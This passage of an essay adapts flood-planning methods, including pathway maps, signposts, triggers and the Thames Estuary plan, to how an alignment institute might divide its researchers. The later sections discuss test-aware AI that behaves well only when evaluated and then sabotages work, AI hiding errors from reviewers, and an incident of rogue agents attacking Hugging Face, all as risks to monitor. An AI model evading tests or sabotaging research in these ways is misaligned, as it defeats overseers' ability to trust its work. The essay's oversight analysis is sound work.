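The institute kept each split until the danger date, so putting half the staff on preparation produced only 80 researcher-years of useful work when help was late.

Suppose the institute realises after two years that automated research won't help in time, and moves everyone to human research. It gets 40 researcher-years from the first two years and 80 from the last two, or 120 in total. The best of the three original splits produced 128 in that future, so the regret falls from 48 to 8. If the institute takes three years to recognise the problem, it gets 100. With perfect foresight, it would have put everyone on human research from the start and got 160, so adapting recovers only part of the loss.

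These figures assume that people can change jobs immediately without losing productivity. Flood planners can't assume that a sea wall can be built or altered immediately, and their methods account for how long each change takes.

### From single actions to pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gives steps for building a plan from pathways, or sequences of actions.

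Planners first set a measurable goal, such as no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. They then list possible actions and work out each one's tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting the goal. For a sea wall, that might be 50 cm of sea-level rise. Planners use scenarios to estimate when the tipping point might be reached, perhaps 2060 if the sea rises quickly and 2100 if it rises slowly. People who disagree about the climate can still agree on the tipping point. The date only has to be roughly right, for example "between 40 and 60 years from now".

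Next, the planners draw the possible sequences of actions, in which a new action takes over whenever the previous one reaches its tipping point. They drop sequences in which one action rules out the next, or in which they would build something huge long before it is needed. They choose their first actions from the remaining sequences and pay for measures that keep the other good sequences possible, such as reserving land. Then they monitor conditions and start each new action early enough for it to be working when the old one fails. If a replacement wall takes 15 years to plan and build, they must decide on it at least 15 years before the tipping point.

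Dynamic adaptive planning, an older method that Haasnoot and colleagues call adaptive policymaking, starts with a single basic plan and protects it. Planners identify how the plan could fail, act now against the likely problems, and hedge against the uncertain ones. They also prepare responses to use later, from small corrections to a complete reassessment. For example, if the institute's basic plan split effort equally between human research and preparation, it could hedge by having the preparation staff spend one day a week on human research, so that they could return to it quickly.

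This method is good at finding weaknesses but gives little guidance on the order of actions. Planners can see the order on a map of pathways, but they still need a way to turn it into a plan. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the map to compare sequences and the older method to keep the chosen sequence on track.

### How to read a pathway map

Haasnoot and colleagues drew such a map for fresh water in the Rhine delta, where a large lake, the IJsselmeer, stores water for dry periods. The map looks like a metro map, with a horizontal line for each action. Time runs from left to right, so a planner can't go back. A reader starts on the line for current policy and follows it to a terminal, which marks the tipping point. Circles before the terminal show where to change to another line.

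On the map, the current policy would last about 30 years. Raising the lake by 10 cm, which the existing dikes and sluices allowed, would meet the goal until 2050–2060. Raising it by 60 cm would meet the goal until 2070–2090 but require new infrastructure. The map has two time axes, one for each climate scenario, because the same tipping point comes sooner in a drier future.

Haasnoot and colleagues also marked the routes that three kinds of people might prefer: those who trust government control, those who put nature first and those who favour markets. All three groups could accept using water more efficiently as a first step, though their routes split later. The map was only an illustration, based largely on expert judgement. Later model results suggested that current policy might last about 50 years, so a planner should be ready to revise the map.

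### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used this approach since 2012, when the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the Thames Estuary with its partners. The plan covers about 1.4 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The agency designed it for 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, but planners could adapt it to as much as 2.7 metres, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

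London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. Walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes when a higher tide would spill over them. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* gives the limit as an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls would let higher tides through safely and keep closures below the limit for longer. Higher walls wouldn't help with the largest storm tides, however, and the Environment Agency expects the barrier to stop giving enough protection against them in about 2070.

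#### Options and decision dates

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier's future. Two upgrade the existing barrier, one with extra flood storage on four areas of marsh. Two build a new barrier downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three use a second set of gates, with locks for ships, at one of those sites or at the existing barrier. The agency can't yet justify the cost of a second set of gates, but it expects London to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses now.

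The agency plans to choose an option by 2040 and have it working by 2070. In the meantime it has to secure rights to the land for every option, because a housing estate on the riverbank could rule one out. It will also raise the walls in stages. The required heights are fixed, but the deadlines will move if the sea rises faster than expected.

#### What the reviews changed

The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to the number of people and properties on the floodplain. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the 2021 review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster.

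The 2023 update made large changes, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

| Part of the plan | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for choosing the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Options for the barrier | Two favoured | All still open, because their costs and benefits had moved closer together |
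| Time needed to plan downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Date for the new option to be working | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved because of a new simulation of how often the barrier would have to close. Brand and Haigh explain that the simulation included newer climate data and tidal cycles that peak every few years. The planners had also badly underestimated how long their preparations would take. If a plan allows five years for work that takes 15, the work would finish late even if it started when the plan said it should.

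The last row of the table may now be wrong as well. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials think London may need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. At that pace, work would have had to start in 2020 to finish by 2050, and a 2060 deadline would leave four years to decide. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. The higher upstream walls meant to reduce closures aren't due until 15 years later, and some people at the agency doubt that the upstream work is feasible because it involves so many landowners.

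These are officials' views as reported by a newspaper, and the published plan still gives 2070 as the date. If the officials are right, the planners behind one of the world's best-known adaptive plans may have recognised its most important deadline too late, even though they reviewed the plan regularly and the threat was slow-moving. London is still in a better position than if its planners had settled on one barrier in 2012 and never reviewed the choice. Nobody can say how much better, because there is no second London with a fixed plan to compare it with. Haasnoot and colleagues cite the same difficulty for planning methods in general.

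### A pathway map for the institute

The institute can draw a similar map. Its goal is the lower of the two minimums it considered earlier, 120 researcher-years of useful research before the danger date. It starts with half its staff on preparation and has three other actions available. The map is new, and its figures are illustrative.

| Action | When it is possible | When it stops meeting the goal | What it could close off |
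|---|---|---|---|
| Half on preparation, half on human research | Now | After year 2, if help will be late | A quick return to human research, as 20 people get out of practice |
| Everyone on human research | At any time | If the institute switches in year 2 and the danger date comes before year 4 | Later use of AI help, if the reviewers leave and access to compute lapses |
| Preparation staff supervise AI research | When help arrives, if the institute has compute and trained reviewers | If less than 20% of the AI's research is sound | Independent checks, if nobody still does research without AI |
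| Press for a slowdown | Now, alongside the others | If companies and governments act too late or not at all | Access to the unreleased models of companies it criticises |

If automated help comes late, each year that 20 people spend on preparation takes 20 researcher-years from a possible 160. The institute can lose 40 and still reach 120, so those 20 people can spend at most two years on preparation. If they need six months to hand over their projects and catch up on new ones, the institute has to decide within 18 months of the start whether to move them to research.

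If no help has arrived by year 2, the institute should move everyone to human research without waiting to find out which future it is in. The danger date might still be in year 4, or progress might be slow, with help in year 4 and danger in year 8, and the institute may not be able to tell which. If progress turns out to be slow, switching gives it 680 researcher-years, 93 fewer than if it had kept half the staff on preparation until help arrived and then moved them. But if it waits like that and the danger date is in year 4, it gets only 80 and misses its goal. The loss of 93 is easier to accept because it comes from a very large total.

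If help does arrive in year 2, further preparation no longer affects the result, so those 20 people are free. They could do 40 researcher-years of human research in the remaining two years. The AI produces the equivalent of 200 researcher-years in that time, so having them supervise its research would be better only if this raised the share that is sound by more than 20 percentage points, for example from 50% to over 70%. Catching unsound research is worth more if it is misleading as well as worthless. If each unsound result does half as much harm as a sound one does good, the goal requires about 47% of the AI's research to be sound, compared with 20% if the errors are harmless.

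#### Moves that are hard to reverse

Some changes on the map look reversible but aren't. An institute that lets its theorists go in year 1 may find in year 2 that they have joined AI companies or left the field. If the people who move to human research are only half as productive there, switching in year 2 gives 100 researcher-years instead of 120, the same as switching a year late. The institute can reduce this risk by rotating staff between the two sides, which would slow each side only slightly.

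Compute is a harder problem. Even if the preparation is finished and good AI researchers exist in year 2, companies may be using nearly all their chips themselves and refuse to sell access. The institute would then get 80 researcher-years instead of 280, the same as if it had no AI researchers. The earlier table lists a lead time of up to a year for compute access, so the institute should start negotiating in year 1 at the latest. It should ask for an option to buy computing time, if any company will sell one, because it doesn't yet know whether it will need the time.

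Training reviewers takes one to two years, so it has to start almost immediately if they are to supervise AI in year 2. Reviewers and compute access, like the land along the Thames, are worth securing before the institute knows which route it will take.

### Slowing development as an option

Three of the institute's actions divide a fixed amount of time in different ways, and the fourth is an attempt to get more time. It belongs on the map because a delay could still let the plan succeed if the institute recognises a problem too late. If the institute switches to human research in year 3, it gets 100 researcher-years by year 4, and a delay of only six months would raise that to 120.

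The value of a delay depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. Suppose the institute keeps half its staff on preparation throughout and help arrives on time, for a total of 280 researcher-years. A one-year slowdown before help arrives would probably delay the help too, since the help and the danger come from the same kind of progress. Help would then come in year 3 and the danger date in year 5, raising the total to 340. If developers instead waited an extra year after help arrived before building anything more dangerous, the total would be 400. The later delay adds twice as many researcher-years because the AI researchers can work during it.

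Nick Bostrom reaches a similar view about timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but for different reasons. He considers only the interests of people alive now, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease unless technology prevents it. On this view, superintelligence is like a dangerous operation for a patient with a fatal illness, and even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best course is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

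A rough calculation shows how such an argument can favour some delay. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. If a successful superintelligence would save them and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A reduction that large might be easy to achieve in the first year of a pause, when thousands of AI researchers can study the system that developers are about to deploy, but much harder by the tenth year.

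People who also care about future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk, because a catastrophe would destroy far more than the lives of people alive today. They could reject Bostrom's willingness to accept high risks and still agree with him about when a pause does the most good. The main argument for slowing down earlier is that developers may not recognise the right moment. If they move fast until they have a dangerous system, it may already be too late to pause.

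Any slowdown faces practical objections. The most careful company might stop while its rivals carry on, leaving less careful companies in the lead. Chips and ideas could accumulate during a complete halt and then produce the single large jump in progress that Cotra wants to avoid. Governments could also enforce a slowdown badly, for example by restricting the open research that outside safety groups depend on while leaving secret projects alone.

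An institute with 40 researchers can't slow down the industry by itself, but it can prepare the case for a pause by working out what evidence would justify one, what researchers would do with the time, and what would show that it was safe to continue. Two people could do this in two years, using four researcher-years. A one-year delay is worth at least 40 researcher-years to an institute with everyone on human research, so the work would make up for the time spent if it raised the chance of such a delay by ten percentage points. That is a lot to expect from two people, but everyone else would get the extra year too. If 25 similar institutes benefited equally, an increase of 0.4 points would be enough.

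The institute should probably make this small investment at the start. Slowing development requires agreement between companies, and perhaps between countries, so it may have the longest lead time of any action considered here. If the institute waits until its other plans have failed to consider the idea, it will almost certainly be too late. Because it risks losing access to companies' models, the institute has reason to publish conditions for a pause that any developer could accept in advance, and to leave public campaigning to other organisations.

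### Months instead of decades

An obvious objection to adaptive plans is that AI may advance too quickly for people to adapt. London has had 14 years to revise its plan, and the sea is still rising by millimetres a year. The institute has four years in total, and crunch time might last a few months. Adaptive plans work best when people can detect a trend and carry out a change faster than conditions are changing. If AI's abilities jumped suddenly, there would be no trend to detect and too little time to carry out a change.

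Flood planners also get second chances. After the catastrophic North Sea flood of 1953, London built the Thames Barrier, which opened about 30 years later. The institute can't rely on a disaster to reveal that its plan has failed.

This objection defeats any plan that consists mainly of watching and reacting. The Thames plan is also a warning, because it may have missed its moment to act even though it had decades. But a short time-scale doesn't make a fixed plan better. If help is late, an institute that can't switch gets 80 researcher-years, while one that can switch and recognises the problem a year before the danger date gets 100. Even slow adaptation helps, as long as the plan doesn't depend on adapting quickly.

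The objection doesn't change the order in which the institute commits to things. If crunch time might last six months, anything that takes longer than that to set up has to be in place before crunch time starts. So the institute has to train reviewers, record research and negotiate for compute now, whatever it thinks of the odds. It can leave much of the work on problem statements until later, as long as the people who understand the problems are still there.

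The other is a margin for late recognition, which the institute can build into its starting split. If help is late, every person on preparation costs one researcher-year for each year before the switch. The institute can afford to lose 40, so:

most people on preparation at the start = 40 ÷ years until the switch takes effect

| When the switch is sure to have taken effect | Most people on preparation | Useful research if help is on time |
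|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 20 | 320 |
| Year 3 | 13 | 292 |
| Never before the danger date | 10 | 273 |

The last column assumes that the preparation staff move to human research when help arrives in year 2. An institute that is confident it will act within two years can start with an even split. If it expects to argue about the evidence for another year, it should start with 13 people on preparation and accept 28 fewer researcher-years when help is on time. The ten-person split from the stress test needs no switch, so it is the right choice for an institute that doubts it would ever admit the plan had failed. The Thames planners' estimate of their lead time doubled or tripled in 11 years, so most organisations should probably choose a larger margin than they think they need.

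No margin protects against every future. In the stress test, if the danger date falls in year 3 and AI doesn't help, an institute that starts with an even split and switches in year 2 gets only 80 researcher-years. It would reach 120 only if somebody delayed the danger date by a year.

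## Choosing signposts and setting triggers

The sooner the institute would notice that automated help will be late, the more people it can safely put on preparation. To notice in time, it has to decide beforehand what to watch and what reading would make it act. A signpost is an indicator that planners watch to learn which future is unfolding. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which they make a change agreed in advance. For example, the number of times the Thames Barrier closes each year is a signpost. If London's planners agreed to start work on a replacement once the average reached 30 closures a year, 30 would be the trigger.

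### How Dutch planners designed their monitoring

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes a method developed for the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water. Most monitoring checks whether an organisation did what it planned and whether the plan worked. An adaptive plan also needs monitoring that shows when to take the next action and whether that action still makes sense.

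The planners start from the plan itself. They list its main decisions, its tipping points and the assumptions that would make it fail if they were wrong. They work out which developments could bring a decision forward or undermine an assumption, and what they could measure to detect each one. They then test whether each candidate signpost meets three requirements:

- Measurable: somebody can observe the signpost and tell when it reaches its trigger value.
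- Timely: the change shows up early enough to prepare and carry out the response.
- Reliable: the signpost rarely raises a false alarm or misses a real change.

A signpost should also convince the people who have to act on it, and someone with the authority to act should be responsible for responding. Being convincing often conflicts with giving early warning. Flood damage would convince politicians, but severe floods are rare and have many causes, so a trend in damage takes a long time to detect. Sea level and average river flow are less dramatic but give earlier warning. The Dutch storm-surge barriers seldom close, so planners also count the more frequent alarms for a possible closure.

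Finally, planners choose a combination of signposts, because one signal rarely justifies changing a complex plan. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that planners who ignore correlation between signposts will become overconfident, like a company that counts ten related safety tests as independent.

How strong a signal needs to be depends on the response it would trigger. One proposal is to call a trend strong if there is less than a 5% chance of seeing one like it without any real change, and weak if the chance is as high as 25%. A weak signal can justify further research or preparation that takes few resources. When the Delta Programme's experts warned that the sea might rise faster than expected, the government commissioned more research and did not change the building schedule.

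The stress test can suggest what to monitor. In *Using Robust Decision Making*, Smits (2024) tried this for a wastewater plant in New Zealand that will eventually have to move because of rising seas. Smits searched simulated futures for the conditions in which the water rose too high, then used the factors in those conditions as signposts. In the institute's stress test, the even split failed when help arrived after year 3 or when only a tenth of the AI's research was sound. The institute therefore needs signposts for when help will arrive and how sound it will be. Smits did not consider timing, so the institute has to add the lead times itself.

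### Six candidate signposts

Nobody appears to have published a monitoring plan for dividing alignment effort, so this table is new.

| Signpost | What it indicates | Who can see it | How it misleads | Which way it should move effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention rate: share of AI research tasks in which a person has to step in | How close AI is to doing research unaided | AI companies; outsiders on their own tasks | It also falls if people stop checking or give AI easier tasks | Falling: secure compute and reviewers. Stalled: human research |
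| Transfer: share of AI-found methods that work on production models | Whether results on small models matter in practice | AI companies, which choose what to publish | Failures may go unpublished | Rising: hand more experiments to AI. Low: better measures and human research |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether people could trust AI research | Anyone who runs an audit | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones | High: use more AI research. Low: better checking and human research |
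| Speed-up of capabilities research compared with alignment research | Whether help is likely to come before danger | AI companies and assessors with access | Progress in alignment is much harder to measure | Capabilities pulling ahead: human research and the case for a slowdown. Alignment keeping up: preparation |
| Share of AI labour given to alignment | How much help there will be | AI companies | Companies can relabel other work as alignment | Rising: problem statements and checking. Low: human research |
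| Serious incidents involving misaligned AI | Whether safeguards are keeping up | The company first, others if it discloses them | They are rare, and better reporting looks like more danger | Towards safeguards, checking and the case for a slowdown |

The institute can measure only the first and third of these without a company's cooperation. It could record interventions on its own projects, using whatever models it can buy. OpenAI's published intervention figure covers all its research, not just alignment.

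A signpost can be easier to interpret alongside another. If people intervene less in an AI's work but still catch most planted errors, the AI is probably improving. If they also catch fewer planted errors, they may have stopped checking.

There is very little evidence on transfer so far. The two trials on Claude models described earlier, one disappointing and one promising, are too few to establish a trend. For now, the institute should keep a list of attempts and ask companies to report failures as well as successes.

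Serious incidents get attention, but people may disagree about what they mean. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that if this did not count as crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of attack. The institute should therefore define a serious incident precisely enough that two people reading the same report would classify it the same way. It should also count near misses, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked, for the same reason the Dutch count barrier alarms.

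Incidents can change what companies do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack as one reason for more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

### Planted-error audits

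In a planted-error audit, an organisation puts known flaws into research and records how many of them reviewers catch. The test of altered machine-learning papers described earlier is similar, but it measured how well AI models judged published designs. The institute needs to know how well its own reviewers check the kind of AI research it plans to use.

An organiser outside the review team would take studies that experts have already checked closely and add one serious flaw to some of them, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data. Reviewers would receive both the flawed and the unaltered studies, unlabelled and mixed in with ordinary submissions. The unaltered studies are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The organiser would need to keep the answer key from the reviewers and from any AI being assessed, and to withdraw the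 flawed studies before anyone relies on them.

The institute can calculate the catch rate it needs from its goal of 120 researcher-years. Suppose help arrives in year 2, 30% of the AI's results are sound, and each unsound result people accept does half as much harm as a sound one does good. The institute then reaches its goal only if reviewers catch at least 71% of the unsound results. All these figures are illustrative.

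A small audit can't show whether reviewers meet that standard. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. If each error took a day to design, 100 of them would take somewhat less than half a researcher-year and cost the foundation roughly $140,000.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors, of which they missed three. This assumes real and planted errors are equally hard to find. Real ones may well be harder, especially if a scheming AI has hidden them, so the institute should treat the catch rate as a best case. The institute could also ask an AI to design the most subtle flaws it can and see whether reviewers catch them.

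Having two people review each altered study would also show how often both miss the same error, and so how much a second reviewer helps.

### Setting the trigger

As with the sea wall, Haasnoot and colleagues count back from the tipping point by the lead time to find the latest moment for a decision. When a signpost changes at a steady rate, this gives a simple rule:

trigger value = tipping value − (change per quarter × quarters of lead time)

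Suppose the institute wants to be ready to supervise AI research by the time people have to intervene in only 20% of tasks. Haasnoot and colleagues call such a threshold an opportunity tipping point, where conditions become good enough for a new action to be worthwhile. The intervention rate is falling by 5 percentage points a quarter, and arranging compute and training supervisors takes three quarters. The institute should start preparing when the rate reaches 20 + (5 × 3) = 35%, because if it waited for 20%, it would be ready nine months late.

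The lead time should include every delay between the change and a working response. If the latest figures are always a quarter old and the board takes another quarter to decide, the lead time grows to five quarters and the trigger rises to 45%.

The rate could also fall faster than expected. If it fell by 10 points a quarter, an institute that started preparing at 35% would be ready four and a half months late. To be ready on time, it would have to start at 50%. But if the rate then fell by only 5 points a quarter, the institute would be ready nine months early and would have to pay for supervisors and compute it couldn't yet use. It could avoid most of that cost by preparing in two stages. At 50% it could begin training people, which takes a long time and is useful anyway, and negotiate an option on compute. It would pay for the compute only when the rate reached 35%.

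Measured rates also vary by chance. A rate of 35% measured on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points either way, nearly two quarters' worth of change. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is about three points. An institute with few tasks could wait for two consecutive readings beyond the trigger before acting, but this adds another quarter to the lead time, so the trigger would need to be set earlier.

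The same rule applies to signposts that get worse. If reviewers must catch at least 71% of errors, and the share they catch is falling by 3 points a quarter, and retraining them takes a year, the institute should start retraining them when the share falls to 83%.

### The cost of false alarms and misses

Suppose AI help hasn't arrived by year 2, and the institute still has half its staff on preparation. To keep the example simple, assume only two of the earlier futures are still possible: late help, with danger in year 4, and slow progress, with help in year 4 and danger in year 8.

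| Choice in year 2 | Late help | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Keep half the staff on preparation | 80 | 693 |
| Move everyone to human research | 120 | 680 |
| Cost of choosing wrongly | 40 | 13 |

If the institute misses the signs of late help, it loses 40 researcher-years. If it abandons preparation because of a false alarm, it loses 13. Let *p* be the probability that help will be late. Moving everyone pays on average when:

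40*p* > 13(1 − *p*)

Acting is better than waiting when *p* is above 25%, because a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The institute should therefore act on fairly weak evidence.

However, the figure of 13 holds only if an institute that kept half its staff on preparation would leave them there until year 8. An institute that would instead move them to human research once help arrived in year 4 has more to lose by abandoning preparation early. It would lose the 93 researcher-years calculated earlier if the alarm were false, and moving everyone in year 2 would be worthwhile only if late help were more than 70% likely.

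An institute that has to reach 120 researcher-years doesn't need either percentage, because moving everyone is the only option that reaches that minimum in both futures. If the institute cares about the average instead, it has to estimate a probability, which the stress test was meant to avoid.

It needs only a rough one, though, and signposts can help people with different odds agree. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of late help at 20% and another puts it at 80%. They agree that a signal, such as capabilities research speeding up much faster than alignment research, is four times as likely if help will be late as if it won't. After seeing it, the first adviser should raise the estimate to 50% and the second to 94%. If the threshold for moving everyone is 25%, both are now above it and can agree to move. If the threshold is 70%, a second, independent signal of the same strength would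 bring them into agreement by raising the first adviser's estimate to 80%. The advisers can agree on the strength of each signal before anyone knows whether it will appear, when neither has a decision to defend.

### AI companies' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI already have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. These thresholds could serve as signposts, but the companies wrote them to decide on safeguards, not on how much effort to put into alignment.

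Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by nine, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

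OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
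|---|---|---|
| Increase in pace | 2 times, observed or expected | 5 times, for several months (Critical) |
| What meeting the threshold requires | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better tests for jailbreaks, and public reports with outside review | Stronger security at High; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
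| What it does not require | A pause, or a larger share of effort on alignment | A larger share of effort on alignment |

Anthropic's threshold once had stricter consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge partly because competitors might carry on. Anthropic now recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. It plans a separate framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

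OpenAI's Critical level has stronger consequences on paper, but progress would have to speed up far more to reach it. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines the safeguards it would need at that level. It also points out that no outside body evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although several evaluated it for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these details may soon change.

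Anthropic's threshold has already been tested in practice. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

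The institute shouldn't move staff because of that announcement alone, since it concerns capabilities and doesn't show how useful AI is for alignment. But it is a good reason to recalculate every trigger with faster rates of change and to check whether a lead time of three quarters is still short enough.

### When signposts fail

Some measures stop working as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of these abilities have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for further improvement to show. The institute should prepare a harder test well before scores get that high.

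People can also change a number without changing what it is supposed to measure. A manager who wants a lower intervention rate could tell staff to step in less often, and a company could count ordinary monitoring of its products as alignment research. Tracking the intervention rate alongside the number of planted errors caught helps, because staff who intervene less will probably catch fewer of those errors. The institute could also keep some audit tasks secret and replace them after each round. These precautions make gaming harder, but a company that controls all the data could still mislead outsiders.

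#### Private data

Companies hold the data behind most of the table. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers. An assessor may also need the company's permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

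Outside assessment across several companies is a partial remedy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Funders could ask such assessors for answers that reveal less than the underlying data. For example, a company might refuse to publish what share of its AI labour goes to alignment but let an assessor confirm whether it is above 5%. The institute should also decide in advance how to treat missing figures. If a company stops reporting a figure, the cautious response is to assume that the figure has got worse.

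#### Signals that come too late

A measure of progress in released models reflects research done months earlier. Zinner notes that Anthropic warned investors it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, then added a week later that this had already happened. If a company with full access to its own data can miss an acceleration, an outside institute probably will too.

One way to gain time is to act on expectations, as Anthropic did in November. Outsiders can't easily check that decision, though, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it. Another way is to act when nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this in August with the cyber abilities of its Astra model, and by 1 September it had enough evidence to conclude in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. Acting before a crossing is confirmed causes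 more false alarms, so it suits responses that are easy to reverse.

The institute can also set a date as a trigger, which works even if every other signpost fails. It could agree now to start moving its preparation staff at the 18-month deadline calculated earlier, unless there is good evidence that help is about to arrive. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly accept that waiting for a signal is sometimes too risky, particularly when responding takes a long time and being late would be disastrous.

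#### AI that behaves well only when tested

The hardest failure to detect is an AI that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An AI that behaved this way could make several signposts look good at once by doing careful research in audits, causing no incidents and needing few interventions, and could then sabotage important work.

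Passing a test is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise the test. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If it would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. In both cases, a failure would be strong evidence of misalignment.

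Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, and can compare behaviour in tests with logs of ordinary use. They can also check whether their methods detect the problem in models that other researchers have secretly trained to misbehave. Anthropic plans to test its auditing methods against deliberate attempts to defeat them. None of this would reliably catch a model that could still recognise the tests despite the assessors' efforts to disguise them.

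The institute should therefore set its signposts so that shifting effort away from automated research takes less evidence than shifting effort towards it. One confirmed case of sabotage by a model should be enough for the institute to stop relying on that model's work. After a run of good results, the institute should increase its reliance only in steps, starting with research that people can check without the model's help.

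## Moving people, money and compute when a trigger fires

The institute should decide how it will respond to a trigger while the trigger is still far off and nobody's project depends on the answer. If it waits until its 18-month deadline to discuss who should move, the discussion may use up the six months it allowed for people to learn their new work. The table shows one way to write down the response, with illustrative details.

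| Question | The institute's answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The research director. The board has ten working days to stop the move, which otherwise goes ahead |
| By when? | Five people start to move in the first month, and everyone has finished by the end of year 2 |
| How much moves? | All 20 people on preparation |
| What would reverse it? | AI research that passes two blind audits in a row |
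| Who checks? | An outside researcher, who tells the board after three months what each person is actually working on |

Under this rule, a divided board can't block the move simply by failing to decide.

The condition for reversing a move should also be well away from the trigger. An intervention rate measured on 100 tasks can be off by about nine percentage points. If the institute bought compute when the rate fell to 35% and cancelled it whenever the rate rose back above that, chance alone could make it buy and cancel repeatedly. It could instead cancel only when the rate rose above 45%.

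### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI's best-known promise to support alignment research left most of these questions open. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. It called the new Superalignment team its main research bet, but expected many other teams to contribute.

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. OpenAI reassessed the team's compute budget every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. According to one source, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5%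 a year for four years, or very little until the final year.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, and reassigned them within the company.

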